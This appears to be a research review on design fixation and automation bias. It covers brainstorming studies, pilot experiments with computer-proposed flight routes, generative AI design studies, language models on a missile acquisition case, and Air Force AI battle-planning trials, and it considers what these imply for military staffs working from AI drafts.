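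Observation avoids some of these problems. Carkett tracked and shadowed engineers in the conceptual design department of an aerospace company, and sorted the barriers to creativity into thirteen categories. Some arose in daily work and others from the organization or its strategy. But finding out what the engineers would have designed without a particular example requires a comparison group, which observation alone doesn't provide.

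### Groups that see one another's ideas

*Collaborative fixation* (Kohn and Smith, 2010) tested whether people fixate on their colleagues' suggestions. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes the three experiments, in which undergraduates spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University.

In the first experiment, some students could read the ideas of three other group members in a chat window, while others worked alone. The researchers pooled the lists of the students who had worked alone into comparison groups. These pooled groups produced more ideas and covered more categories than the groups that had exchanged ideas. Fixation could explain the difference, but reading a chat window also takes time, and people may hold back odd ideas when others are watching.

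The second experiment tested fixation more directly. Each student had one partner, who secretly worked for the researchers and contributed between one and twenty common ideas on topics such as food and transportation. Students who saw many of these ideas covered fewer categories but explored the suggested topics in more depth. Their ideas were less novel, but the total number of ideas did not change significantly.

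The students stayed with the topics they had seen, which does not fit well with Perttula and Liikkanen's explanation that examples merely use up the easy ideas. If the partner had used up the obvious ideas about transportation, students should have moved on to other topics. A staff given a draft might likewise make many good suggestions about bridges, such as approach routes, smoke, traffic control and repair teams, without considering another way to cross.

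In the third experiment, students saw common ideas only during the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86 percent more ideas in the second half and covered 57 percent more categories. The break had no effect on students who had not seen the common ideas. But Kohn calls the findings on breaks mixed in the dissertation *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*. A staff has plenty of breaks over two days, but its officers would return to the draft each time, whereas Kohn and Smith's students received no more suggestions.

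People can also converge on the same ideas without talking to each other if they use the same source. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a team's ability to innovate* describes an experiment in which 256 undergraduates had three minutes to list unusual uses for a shield or an umbrella, some with access to Google and some without. The article concludes that the searches hurt teams. Teams benefit partly from their members thinking of different things, and they lose some of that benefit if everyone starts from the same search results or the same draft.

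### Effort already invested

People may also stick with an idea because they have put work into it. Cherickal Viswanathan asked participants to design paper clips. Some only sketched them, while others built them from steel wire or plastic. People who spent more time building their first ideas tended to stay with variations on them, which he attributes to sunk cost. The models built in plastic had significantly less variety than those in the other conditions.

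Building models also corrected people's mistaken beliefs about what would work, so more of their ideas met the requirements. Viswanathan and Linsey (2013) conclude that physical models do not inherently cause fixation, and they recommend making early models quickly and cheaply.

Testing a physical model can also reveal copied mistakes. In *A Study on the Role of Physical Models*, Viswanathan, Atilola and colleagues found that designers copied undesirable features from examples even after a warning, which made their designs more complicated and less effective. But when the designers tested what they had built, they found the flaws and fixed them. The nearest equivalent for a military plan is wargaming, which plans cells in exercises often skip.

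A staff puts no effort into writing an AI draft, so it may find the draft easier to abandon than a plan of its own. That advantage probably fades as the staff develops the draft. After a day of building a synchronization matrix around the northern bridges, the officers have put a lot of work into the draft's scheme, even though none of them thought of it.

### Rank, division of labor and shared documents

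None of these experiments tested the effect of rank. Linsey and colleagues spread senior and junior faculty evenly across their groups, but each person worked alone, so a full professor could not influence an assistant professor. Kohn and Smith's participants were all undergraduates. In a headquarters, a chief of staff who praises the draft might keep officers from mentioning alternatives they had already thought of. The staff would then consider fewer plans even if no individual officer was fixated. Fradera notes that sharing ideas anonymously can reduce the social pressure against wild suggestions, but a brainstorming exercise among students is weak evidence of how well this would work under a commander.

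The experiments did not reproduce a staff's division of labor either, since every participant worked on the same question. Specialists might protect a staff from fixation by questioning different parts of the draft, as Grange questioned the buffers. But they might also each improve their own part, leaving nobody responsible for proposing a different scheme. For example, the artillery officer could plan fires well around the bridges and the engineer could correctly check the bridges' load limits without either of them reconsidering where to cross.

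Researchers have come closer to reproducing the effect of shared documents. Kohn and Smith's groups read the same suggestions, but these were short ideas rather than a complete plan. The professors saw a complete solution but did not discuss it together. Howard and colleagues' student teams worked together from a finished example, but no team started from the brief alone for comparison.

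## Pilots and dispatchers given a computer's flight plan

In two experiments from the early 1990s, a computer showed airline professionals a complete plan at the start of their own planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) describe the experiment with pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. They wanted to know how a computer's proposals change what planners look at, which alternatives they explore and how they judge those alternatives.

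### The task and the three versions

The pilots did en-route planning, which means changing the route of an aircraft already in the air. If a storm builds across its path, the crew must decide which side to pass on, how much room to leave and how high to fly. The safest choice may take more fuel and time.

The test program used two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the current weather or a one-hour forecast, and the other compared fuel, flight time and distance for up to four routes. Smith, Layton and McCoy explain in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that the researchers built the program after studying five airline crews in a simulator.

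The program came in three versions:

- Sketching: the pilot clicked on one navigational point after another to draw a route. The computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times.
- Request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- Automatic: the pilot had all of these tools, but the computer also displayed a new route as soon as the case began. It used limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The instructions told him that he could accept this route, keep the original one or develop his own.

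Layton and colleagues randomly assigned thirty male pilots from eight major airlines to the three versions, ten to each. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Training took about half of the three-hour session. The pilots then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

The table shows the number of pilots out of ten. Routes on opposite sides of a storm count as different kinds, and a pilot "explored" a kind only if he had a specific route of that kind on the screen.

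| Case and outcome | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flew the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one kind | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: passed the storm on the computer's side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: explored more than one kind | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: flew the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored more than one kind | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: passed the storm on the computer's side | 5 | 5 | 7 |
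| Case 4: explored more than one kind | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Three cases in which the computer's route was sound

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois. All 30 pilots went north of it, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did.

The think-aloud records suggest why. A pilot who sketched had to choose each leg separately. Past the storm, he could turn south toward the destination or continue east for a while, and he zoomed in on that part of the map to choose. He saw that the southern leg ran close to the predicted storm, so he asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot wondered aloud "how much further north we could go." Of the 20 pilots with the other two versions, 18 looked at the computer's whole route on the national map, often without displaying the airways,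 and decided that it looked fine.

Pilots who had the computer's route explored less in this case. Layton and colleagues found significant differences both in the routes chosen (p < 0.004) and in the number of pilots who explored more than one kind of route (p < 0.01). But they considered all the northern routes reasonable, so they found less exploration but no resulting harm. The pilots may also have had little reason to explore southern routes, since everyone who did chose a northern one anyway.

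The researchers had made a similar omission. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not foresee that this would affect Case 1. They had looked at the computer's northern route without thinking through what a person drawing his own route would notice.

Case 2 is the clearest example of the computer improving routes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the storm to the south looked smaller, but a southern route ran into headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map. Seven in the request group didn't open it either, yet nine of that group chose a northern route. The computer's suggestion apparently helped some of those seven avoid the slower route even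 though they hadn't checked the winds.

The sketching group in Case 2 explored both sides of the storm most often, but it also chose the less efficient side most often. Considering several kinds of plan didn't help a pilot who had overlooked the wind.

In Case 4, an isolated storm near Dallas was drifting northeast across a route from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Pilots normally pass upwind of a thunderstorm, in this case to the south. The northern route saved about three minutes and 2 percent of the fuel. More pilots in the automatic group went north, as the computer suggested, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, and Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right, because pilots differed in how much fuel they would use to stay farther from the storm.

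### A poor route from a forecast treated as certain

Case 3 tested how pilots would respond to a bad proposal. The flight was two minutes out of Cheyenne, bound for San Antonio, and thunderstorms were scattered over a large area. The tallest reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The pilots had to choose between routes to the west and to the east.

The computer looked for the shortest route that avoided all predicted turbulence and precipitation. It found one to the east, through a gap between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown together and closed the gap. The program could not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program found a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered much better. The stricter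 limits led to the more dangerous route because they applied only to the predicted weather.

A military planning tool could fail in the same way. Suppose the intelligence estimate puts the enemy's reserve 40 kilometers from the river at dawn, and the tool schedules the crossing for dawn. The plan is sound if the reserve stays there, but a staff would also want to know what happens if it moves during the night.

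One sketching pilot flew the poor eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group. Based on these counts, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state in the abstract of *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same pilots, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment." The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30 for the published counts. Chance could produce a difference this large fairly often, even if the two versions had the same effect.

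Sketching also had drawbacks in Case 3. Two pilots each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Another pilot went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. If the count of poor plans included wasteful ones as well as risky ones, the sketching group would look less careful.

### How the proposal affected pilots' reasoning

The records of individual pilots are more informative than the counts. One pilot in the automatic group began by comparing the computer's eastern route with the original, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and accepted the computer's.

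A pilot in the request group also received the eastern route, because he had asked for no turbulence and no precipitation. He too sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence near the end. He raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, spent some time studying how the weather was developing, and chose the western route, accepting that he might have to change it later.

Both men had thought of the better kind of plan and noticed the same fault in it. One fixed the fault, while the other went back to the plan he already had because of it. Several other pilots in the automatic group did much the same as the man who went back. They rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, saw no other plausible alternative, and accepted the eastern route by default. They showed no sign of considering how far to trust the forecast around the eastern route.

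The pilot who had accepted the computer's route said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western one. He evidently knew enough to make the better choice, although being questioned about his decision may have led him to suspect that something was wrong with it.

The one sketching pilot who flew the eastern route made a different mistake. He chose each leg by picking the nearby point that was farther from a storm, and ended up going east without ever comparing east with west. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Drawing a route leg by leg had made pilots more careful in Case 1, but here it kept this pilot from seeing the choice between the two routes.

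### Fixation, automation bias or both

Case 3 does not fit the usual pattern of design fixation. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route, more than in either of the other groups (p < 0.022). The comparison may overstate how much they explored, because the computer had already put one route on their screens. If Layton and colleagues counted that route, a pilot in the automatic group had to add only one route of another kind, while a pilot in the sketching group had to draw both. But at least three of the four who accepted the poor route must also have had an alternative on the screen, so the computer's proposal had not kept them from seeing one.

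Automation bias explains more of what happened in Case 3, particularly the tendency to miss what a machine does not flag. The program gave no warning that the gap might close, and the pilots who accepted the route apparently didn't consider the possibility. But they did check the turbulence forecast and draw alternatives, so a general instruction to check the computer's work might have changed little, and they needed to check the specific assumption that the gap would stay open.

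Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for this reason. In their account, the program's design influenced which display a pilot opened, and the display influenced which questions he thought of. A first idea directed the chess players' attention in a similar way, though Layton's team recorded speech and which displays pilots opened rather than eye movements.

Case 1 looks more like a mixture. Pilots given the computer's route explored fewer kinds of route, as fixated designers do, and most of them also missed the uncertainty at the point where the legs divided. Because every chosen route was acceptable, the case shows only that these pilots explored and checked less, not which would have mattered more if the computer's route had been bad.

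The fixed order of the cases adds another possible cause. By Case 3, pilots with the automatic version had seen two good proposals, and nearly all had accepted both. Some might have learned to trust the program, which would have been reasonable given that record, and others may have got into the habit of accepting its routes. Showing the poor route first to half of the pilots would have helped distinguish the effect of an early plan from the effect of a good track record.

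To reduce these errors, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that a pilot would have to look at the data to choose. They also suggested a warning when a route came too close to a developing storm. They acknowledged that people might then fixate on the computer's set of routes and miss a better one.

### Dispatchers and the timing of the proposal

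In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and help crews change them. According to the abstract, the two experiments differed only in their participants, which would mean about nine dispatchers per version. The abstract lists questions about when the computer's suggestions helped or harmed planning but gives no acceptance figures, so it does not show whether dispatchers were more or less likely than pilots to take the poor route.

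Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) consider the pilots and dispatchers together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. "Brittleness" here means that a system works well in situations its designers anticipated but fails in others. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that seeing a suggestion early in their own evaluation can significantly affect how people assess the situation and compare solutions. If so, the safeguard is weaker than it appears, because the proposal has already influenced the person reviewing it.

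The experiments provide less evidence about timing than this conclusion might suggest. The request and automatic versions differed in when the computer's route appeared, but their results were similar in most respects. In Case 1, nine pilots took the computer's route with each version. In Case 3, three pilots took the poor route with the request version and four with the automatic version. Results differed more between pilots who sketched and pilots who could get a route from the computer with either version.

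The request version was a weak test of delay because pilots could ask for a route before drawing their own, and some asked after only a brief look at the weather. None of the three versions made pilots commit to a plan before seeing the computer's route. The strongest support for showing examples later comes from the design studies, in which early examples seemed to reduce variety more than later ones.

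### Differences from a military staff

Like a military planner, an en-route flight planner has to choose a route under uncertainty, trade safety against time, and work with a plan that may need to change. But each pilot in the study decided alone, whereas on real flights the crew, dispatchers and air traffic controllers all take part. A colleague might have asked about the gap between the storms, or might have missed it too.

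The pilots had roughly 90 minutes for all four cases, compared with about two days for a well-manned plans cell. They could also do their job by accepting the first adequate route, whereas a staff must normally prepare several courses of action. That requirement could make a staff explore more, although the alternatives might be throwaways of the kind Brender describes.

The computer's proposals were also simpler than an AI draft. The program optimized a route against a few stated limits, so a pilot who understood those limits could work out which factors it had left out. A language model's draft covers many more decisions and can include reasons for them, and its omissions may be harder to trace. Written reasons could make the draft more persuasive or reveal an assumption that a route drawn on a map would not show. The flight experiments don't show which is more likely.

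### Later experiments in aviation

No one seems to have published a direct replication with new pilots or dispatchers. In the nearest later experiment, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 novice volunteers at a Federal Aviation Administration research center to reroute aircraft around severe weather. Each route had a score based on weather, congestion and delay, so the researchers knew which was best. A tool recommended one or more routes, and the researchers varied its reliability and the participants' workload from other tasks.

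A less reliable tool hurt participants' performance when they were busy but barely affected it when they had little else to do, because they then had time to evaluate the other routes. Half of the participants had received extra training on how the tool arrived at its recommendations and when to trust it, and they did better than the rest under high workload. Woroch and colleagues could therefore show harm more directly than the pilot study. But their participants chose among routes that someone else had already drawn, so the experiment does not test whether a recommendation keeps people from thinking of a new route.

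*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of AI support for 32 pilots. One recommended a decision when an emergency arose, which encourages a pilot to reason backward from the proposed answer, much as the pilot in Case 3 started with the computer's route before looking at the weather. The other gave no recommendation but continuously helped pilots evaluate their surroundings, including during normal flight. This continuous support helped pilots reason forward from the situation and think beyond the system's limits. With both kinds of support, pilots decided faster, but their forward reasoning could be disrupted. In their comments, the pilots favored tools that gather information quickly over tools that recommend a decision.

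In everyday use, professionals reject many of a computer's proposals. Aerospace America reports on a six-month trial of a program called Flyways at Alaska Airlines, beginning in mid-2020. The program suggests improvements while a dispatcher is planning a route, and dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its suggestions. That rate counts against the idea that people accept whatever a machine proposes, but the dispatchers were weighing each suggestion against a route they had already begun. The rate also doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions.

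## Generative AI and fixation in design and planning tasks

The computer in the flight experiments could only propose routes. Generative AI can produce a picture or a plan for almost any request, so people can use it to look for ideas, develop one in detail, or both. Most experiments on how using it affects fixation have involved students and small design tasks.

### An image generator and a friendly robot

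*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people who used an image generator copied more from an example. Sixty university students with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many character ideas as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. All of them saw an example robot that the researchers had drawn with 14 distinctive features. Twenty students had no other help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney, which generates pictures from a written prompt.

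The researchers scored fixation as the share of the robot's 14 features that appeared in each sketch. Their estimates imply that a typical sketch had about 24 percent of the features when participants used no tool, 33 percent when they used image search and 35 percent when they used Midjourney. Midjourney very probably increased copying, but image search increased it nearly as much. The gap between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty about either estimate.

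Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also report that AI users produced fewer ideas, with less variety and lower originality, though the evidence for these effects is weaker. The table shows the probability that each tool had the stated effect, compared with no tool. Some of the probabilities were calculated from the published odds.

| Effect | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| More copying from the example | 98% | 99% |
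| Fewer sketches | 98% | 76% |
| Less variety | 92% | 86% |
| Lower originality | 80% | 97% |

The probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches at all is only 76 percent. Its users drew 92 of the 277 sketches, or 4.6 each, which is also the average for all 60 students. The effect on originality is more certain but very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was about 0.86 without a tool and 0.83 with Midjourney, a difference that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible.

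The students' prompts help explain the copying. Of their 117 prompts, 44 percent contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "intelligent," and 57 percent contained "robot" or "chatbot." As a result, 44 percent of Midjourney's pictures showed humanoid robots much like the example. One student said of the pictures, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit." In the river case, an officer could similarly steer a planning tool toward a bridge crossing by pasting in an order that mentions the bridges.

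Some students moved away from the robot and then settled on something else. One typed "goddess," received pictures of women and drew three similar women's faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement," because the student had replaced the researchers' example with the AI's. The fixation score does not capture this, since the faces share few features with the robot.

These cases are the closest the experiment comes to fixation on an AI draft. The researchers supplied the example robot, so their main result concerns people who use AI after seeing someone else's example. Sketches did tend to contain more of the robot's features when the latest AI pictures did (a correlation of 0.56). But a student who already wanted to draw a robot would probably have asked for pictures of robots, so the pictures may not have caused the resemblance.

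### Where AI helped designers

Other experiments found that AI made people's designs more creative. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, separates ideation, when designers look for ideas, from implementation, when they turn an idea into a finished design. A laboratory experiment compared design majors, whom the researchers counted as experts, with students of other subjects at the same university.

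During ideation, AI made the work of both novices and design majors more creative and slowed them only slightly. During implementation, it still helped the novices, but design majors took 57 percent longer with AI and their designs were no more creative than those of design majors without it. A second experiment tested a more advanced AI tool with professional designers on a real project to promote a low-income region. AI again made the work more creative during ideation and less efficient during implementation.

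Video recordings showed that experts using AI made many more revisions before they settled on a final design. The researchers attribute this to the Einstellung effect, since experts have a practiced way of finishing a design and the AI introduced a different one. If so, the experts were fixated on their own routine rather than on the AI's proposal. The researchers say the field experiment rules out other explanations. Still, experts might revise more because they notice faults that novices miss, so some of the extra time may be well spent.

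A more novel design is not necessarily more useful. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people designed social media advertisements for a research group, once with AI and once without, in varying order. Five members of the research group (the study's "clients") and 155 online volunteers then rated the 105 designs without knowing which ones involved AI.

Both the clients and the volunteers found the AI-supported designs more creative and more unconventional. Neither found them more useful, and the clients did not think they suited the research group better. Clients praised some as colorful and innovative but criticized others as "too busy." With only five clients, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in usefulness.

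Fu and colleagues also tested whether a 25-minute session with AI changed how people thought afterward, by asking them to list unusual uses for everyday objects and solve anagrams. They found no significant effect overall, though people new to AI showed more divergent thinking afterward than people who had used it before. At least in the short term, working with AI did not noticeably reduce people's ability to come up with ideas on their own.

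In a Delft study, *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), 35 students of user experience design produced 214 concepts with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the work faster and more convenient, but the students seemed to engage less with the problem when they used it. Krajcer and colleagues suggest that this could increase reliance on the tool and lower creative confidence, which could in turn increase reliance further, though longer studies are needed to test this. The more immediate concern for a military staff is that a quick draft could save time but leave officers with a poorer understanding of the problem.

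Much of the apparent conflict over whether AI causes or relieves fixation comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted copied features in students' hand-drawn sketches. The *Information Systems Research* experiments scored novelty, relevance and complexity, and an image generator can add complexity with almost no effort from the designer. Fu and colleagues asked people to judge finished advertisements that AI had helped make. A better advertisement may reflect the AI's contribution and does not show that the designer considered more kinds of advertisement.

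Some of the evidence conflicts, though. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues in which 14 pairs of employees designed party invitations, once with image search and once with an image generator. The generator helped them explore more broadly and build on each other's ideas. Although that conclusion rests partly on participants' own reflections, it is hard to reconcile with the finding that Midjourney users copied at least as much as people who searched for images.

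### Who writes first

In these experiments people used AI while they worked, rather than receiving a finished AI proposal to improve or replace. The nearest comparison is a 2024 advertising study by Chen and Chan, described in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*. Advertisements attracted more clicks on social media when writers used a language model to polish text than when they used it to create text, especially if the writers were not experts.

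The result favors drafting before consulting the model, because a writer who has something to polish has already done some of the thinking. The two methods also differ in how much of the final text the model writes, and that difference alone could explain the gap. Because clicks measure how well an advertisement works, the result is evidence about harm, but it does not show whether writers who began with the model's text considered fewer kinds of advertisement.

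### Repetition in the machine's own designs

Asking an AI for a second proposal helps a person look beyond the first only if the second is different. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, define fixation in a generative model as a state in which "unconscious bias" restricts the range of designs the model explores, so that its output is repetitive or constrained. "Unconscious" is a loose analogy, since the definition concerns output and does not require the model to have a mind. Chen and colleagues attribute fixation to the model's training data and architecture, and also to its users, who may describe the task poorly or write unhelpful prompts.

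In one study, researchers asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney. The designers submitted 96 chairs. One designer wanted something soft and cozy and asked for a chair inspired by a cloud, but ChatGPT kept describing sleek furniture for technology offices, apparently because "cloud" also refers to cloud computing. Another asked for a design based on bamboo and got a chair with "an ergonomic structure." Only two of the 96 pictures showed a chair from the front, and most of the others showed it at an angle of about 45 degrees.

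Chen and colleagues compared these designs with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design competition. By their measures, the AI chairs were about 15 percent closer to one another in shape and 17 percent closer in color, but only 2 percent closer in texture. ChatGPT's written descriptions also seemed less varied. About 68 percent of their distinct keywords did not appear in the Red Dot descriptions, compared with 78 percent the other way around.

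The keyword comparison is weak evidence. The two sets shared 86 keywords, so the score depends only on how many different keywords each set contained, and longer descriptions would usually contain more. The competition entries are also a demanding standard, because they came from many designers answering different briefs. Ten novices working without AI might also have designed chairs more alike than the Red Dot entries. A fairer test would have given people and models the same task.

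The repetition mattered more because nearly all the participants copied ChatGPT's descriptions or prompts straight into Midjourney, and only two changed the prompts themselves. Seven of the ten said they had noticed repetition in ChatGPT's ideas, and eight in Midjourney's, but noticing it did not always lead them to act. One of the more experienced designers did reject all of ChatGPT's proposals as too futuristic and developed his own.

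### Eight models and one missile program

*Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), a student capstone project at the Naval Postgraduate School, comes closer to giving people and models the same task. It uses a case about acquisition, the work of developing and buying weapons. The Joint Common Missile was supposed to arm three kinds of helicopter and a fighter jet. Its managers could develop the whole missile in one step, or field a simpler version first and add capabilities in two or three increments.

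The program office expected development to take 48 months and each missile to cost between $108,000 and $120,000. Independent analysts estimated 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. The services won approval for the single-step strategy in 2004 and canceled the program six months later. Its successor was developed in two increments, the first of which used a simpler seeker and an existing warhead and motor, and was limited to two of the four aircraft.

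Last gave the case to each of eight language models 30 times and told them to treat it as a live decision. He compared their answers with those of 31 acquisition professionals whom Robert Mortlock had surveyed for a 2020 paper.

| | Single step | Two increments | Three increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 professionals | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 runs | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Seven other models, 210 runs | 210 | 0 | 0 |

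The models chose a single step in 96 percent of runs, while 77 percent of the professionals chose increments. Every model except Sonnet also accepted the program office's schedule and cost every time. The models included some from American, French and Chinese companies, and some reasoned at length before answering.

Last suggests that the models followed whatever most of the documents supported. The requirements, the funding plan and the draft schedule all supported a single step, and the independent estimate was one source against many. This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it by adding or removing documents. If he is right, a planning tool might similarly favor the northern bridges when an order, a map and a list of units all point to them and only one engineer's report mentions the quiet bank to the south.

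Some of the gap between the models and the professionals may come from what the professionals had been taught. They were students in a master's program and had discussed the benefits of incremental development in class before they answered, while the models had no such discussion.

Most of the professionals chose increments, as the successor program did, but none of the 31 recommended the combination of parts and aircraft that the services later adopted. The cancellation of one program also does not prove that a single step was the wrong choice, or that increments would have succeeded in 2004.

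Last's statistical tests treat the 240 runs as separate observations, but running one model 30 times with the same prompt is more like questioning one person 30 times than questioning 30 people. It is safer to treat the study as a comparison of eight models, seven of which gave the same answer every time. The study also covers only one case, about buying missiles, so it cannot show how often models would agree on a plan for a battle.

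His counts of biased answers are less reliable. He reports optimism bias in 231 of 240 runs, but his rule for it requires the 48-month schedule, and Sonnet chose a longer schedule in 15 of its single-step runs alone. The correct count is therefore at most 225. For the professionals, he had only group totals, which do not show whether the same person gave all the answers a rule requires.

Last also scored the quality of the answers, mainly by how well they dealt with the risks and the conflicting estimates. The seven uniform models averaged 7.3 out of 15 and Sonnet averaged 11.5. Last estimated an average of 10.3 for the professionals from their group totals. Sonnet's answers were less varied than the professionals' but scored slightly higher. This comparison is only suggestive, since Last did all the scoring himself.

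### Measuring variety with entropy

Last measured variety with Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly a set of answers is spread over the available options. For each option, one takes its share of the answers and multiplies it by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. The sum of these products is the entropy, in bits:

- Professionals: 0.226 × 2.15 + 0.419 × 1.25 + 0.355 × 1.49 ≈ 1.54 bits
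- Models: 0.9625 × 0.055 + 0.0375 × 4.74 ≈ 0.23 bits

The entropy is zero if every answer is the same. With three options, the maximum is about 1.58 bits, when each option gets a third of the answers. The professionals reached 97 percent of the maximum, and the models together reached 15 percent. Sonnet alone reached 56 percent, and each of the other models scored zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same variety, which was about 2.9 for the professionals and 1.2 for the models together.

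High entropy is not a sign of good judgment, since the professionals would probably have scored close to the maximum if each had rolled a die to choose a strategy. Last himself notes that they used the risk data inconsistently, for example by postponing the seeker more often than the riskier warhead. Some of the variety in their choices may have come from confusion about the case.

The result also depends on how answers are categorized, as with the bicycle racks. Two professionals who each chose two increments count as giving the same answer even if one postponed the warhead and the other the jet.

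### Three plans from one model

Last's results suggest that a staff that asks a model for three courses of action might not get three different kinds of plan. With seven of his models, any three runs would have recommended the same strategy. With Sonnet, three runs picked at random would all agree about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for three professionals picked at random.

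These figures apply to separate conversations, because Last started a new chat for each run and had the model choose one of three listed strategies. Last did not test having a model write three plans in the same conversation, where it can take its first plan into account when it writes the second, and a user can tell it to make them different. The three plans might then differ in substance, or mostly in their titles and in which brigade crosses first. A staff would have to check by sorting the plans into kinds, which the Army's test of distinguishability already requires.

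Asking several models might not solve the problem either, since models from five companies mostly gave the same answer in the missile case. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of writing in which AI made people's combined output less diverse. Similarly, if several officers each consulted a tool on their own, they might all produce reasonable plans of the same kind.

Agreement among models could also make a plan look better supported than it is. If three tools all recommend the bridges, an officer may treat that as three independent opinions, although the tools may have learned from much the same material and are certainly working from the same order. Three survey experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, cited by Last, found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice among 2,854 participants. Participants did give more weight to advice that matched stereotypes they already held.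 An officer who favors the bridges might likewise accept a draft that uses them more readily than one that does not.

Last proposes that planning tools lay out strategies at different levels of risk and show where the estimates differ. He also suggests having a second AI criticize the first one's plan. He tested neither idea. A simpler approach is to ask for specific kinds of plan, such as one crossing by bridge, one by pontoon and one by air. That would probably produce more varied drafts, but the officers would have to think of those kinds first.

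## Trials of language models in military planning

Armed forces have begun testing AI on planning tasks, mostly to measure how quickly it produces plans and how many of them would work. Detecting fixation would require other measures, such as how many features of the AI's plan reappear in the staff's plan, how many kinds of plan the staff considers, or how much the plan changes between the draft and the final version. No published trial seems to report any of these. However, one wargame produced an episode that resembles fixation, and other trials give some idea of how good the AI's drafts are and how people use them.

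### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since mid-2025 the US Air Force has run trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams have a week or two to build a tool. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try it on simulated problems. The team developing the Air Force's new battle management system leads the trials, so the results come from an organization with a stake in the tools. According to an Air Force press release reported by Breaking Defense, the tools in the first experiment outperformed people, producing three times as many valid solutions with about the same error rate.

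The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes how the Air Force compared people working alone with people using the tools, scoring them on speed, quantity and quality. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that some of the AI plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. The two accounts could both be accurate, because people working alone make mistakes too.

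Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Those 300 could all be variations on one approach. For example, pairing 15 aircraft with 20 weapons gives 300 combinations, which could all approach the target from the same direction. The tools also ranked their solutions by how well they fit the commander's intent, according to DefenseScoop. An operator may look mainly at the top entry, in which case the list would have much the same effect as a single draft.

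The third experiment, in September 2025, is the most relevant because it dealt with courses of action. In an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley says that six companies and one Air Force team built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship that was adrift.

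| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: courses of action | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| Third experiment: time taken | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Third experiment: viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

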